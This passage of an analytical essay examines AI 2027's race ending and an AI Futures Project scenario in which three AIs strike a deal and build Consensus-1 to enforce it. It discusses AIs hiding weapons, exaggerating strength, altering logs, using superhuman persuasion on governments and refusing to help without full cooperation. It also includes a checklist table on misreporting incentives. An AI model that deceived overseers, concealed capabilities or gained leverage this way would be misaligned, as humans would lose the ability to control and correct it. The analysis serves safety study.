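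Elara-3 could soon become strong enough to defeat the other two, so the three AIs need a firmer arrangement. Governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power while factories make chips that can run only Consensus-1. Veld first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty that protected many nations' interests, and ran into problems with both. But Veld acknowledges borrowing the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* and says the similar endings may reflect a lack of imagination. The two scenarios are therefore weak evidence that real AIs would choose this solution.

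A commenter on the AI Futures Project post pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to prove their strength to get a deal, although they have been hiding their weapons. Veld replied that the two AIs lose little by revealing their weapons, because they would otherwise attack immediately and Elara-3 has no time to prepare. This explains why they would be willing to offer proof, but the scenario never describes any. Their message only confirms what Elara-3 already suspected, and AIs with fewer weapons could have sent the same one.

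The same reader asked why other countries would sign a treaty in which the United States mysteriously gives up its lead. Veld answered that they have few alternatives and that all the AIs, which are superhumanly persuasive, are urging them to sign. Another reader thought Agent-4 would take over the organization it shares with the less capable Chinese AI. Veld replied that the Chinese AI could probably persuade its developers to shut Agent-4 down, since they trust it more. Agent-4 gets its large role by refusing to help at all without full cooperation, though Veld is unsure that its bargaining position is that strong.

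Kokotajlo's team has since recommended a different kind of deal. In their *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China verifiably ban runaway AI development, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040 (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 2026). Limits on development may be hard to verify, but checking them doesn't require anyone to report a utility function.

### The checklist

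These are the answers for the race ending and the three-way deal. Those labeled "inferred" go beyond what the scenarios state.

| Check | *AI 2027*, race ending | AI Futures Project, three-way deal |
|---|---|---|
| What could a party gain by misreporting? | Better terms, mainly by exaggerating its strength (inferred) | A larger share, by exaggerating its strength or hiding its aversion to war (inferred) |
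| Does the bargaining rule reward honesty? | Unknown, because the story names no rule | No; Elara-3's known aversions reduce its share |
| Does each side prefer the deal to fighting? | Yes | Yes, though Elara-3 would probably win |
| Could inspection replace reports? | Doubtful, because Agent-4's goals are unresolved (inferred) | Only partly; Elara-3 detects misalignment, but nobody measures trade-offs |
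| Could a party change its values before inspection? | Yes; Agent-5 has rewritten much of itself (inferred) | Unclear, but Agent-4 does alter its logs |
| Do the parties settle the split? | Presumably, but the story gives no weights | Yes, at 50, 25 and 25 percent |
| Does enforcement depend on trust? | No, if the sides are about equal and the successor works | Not once Consensus-1 runs on most chips, if it works as intended |
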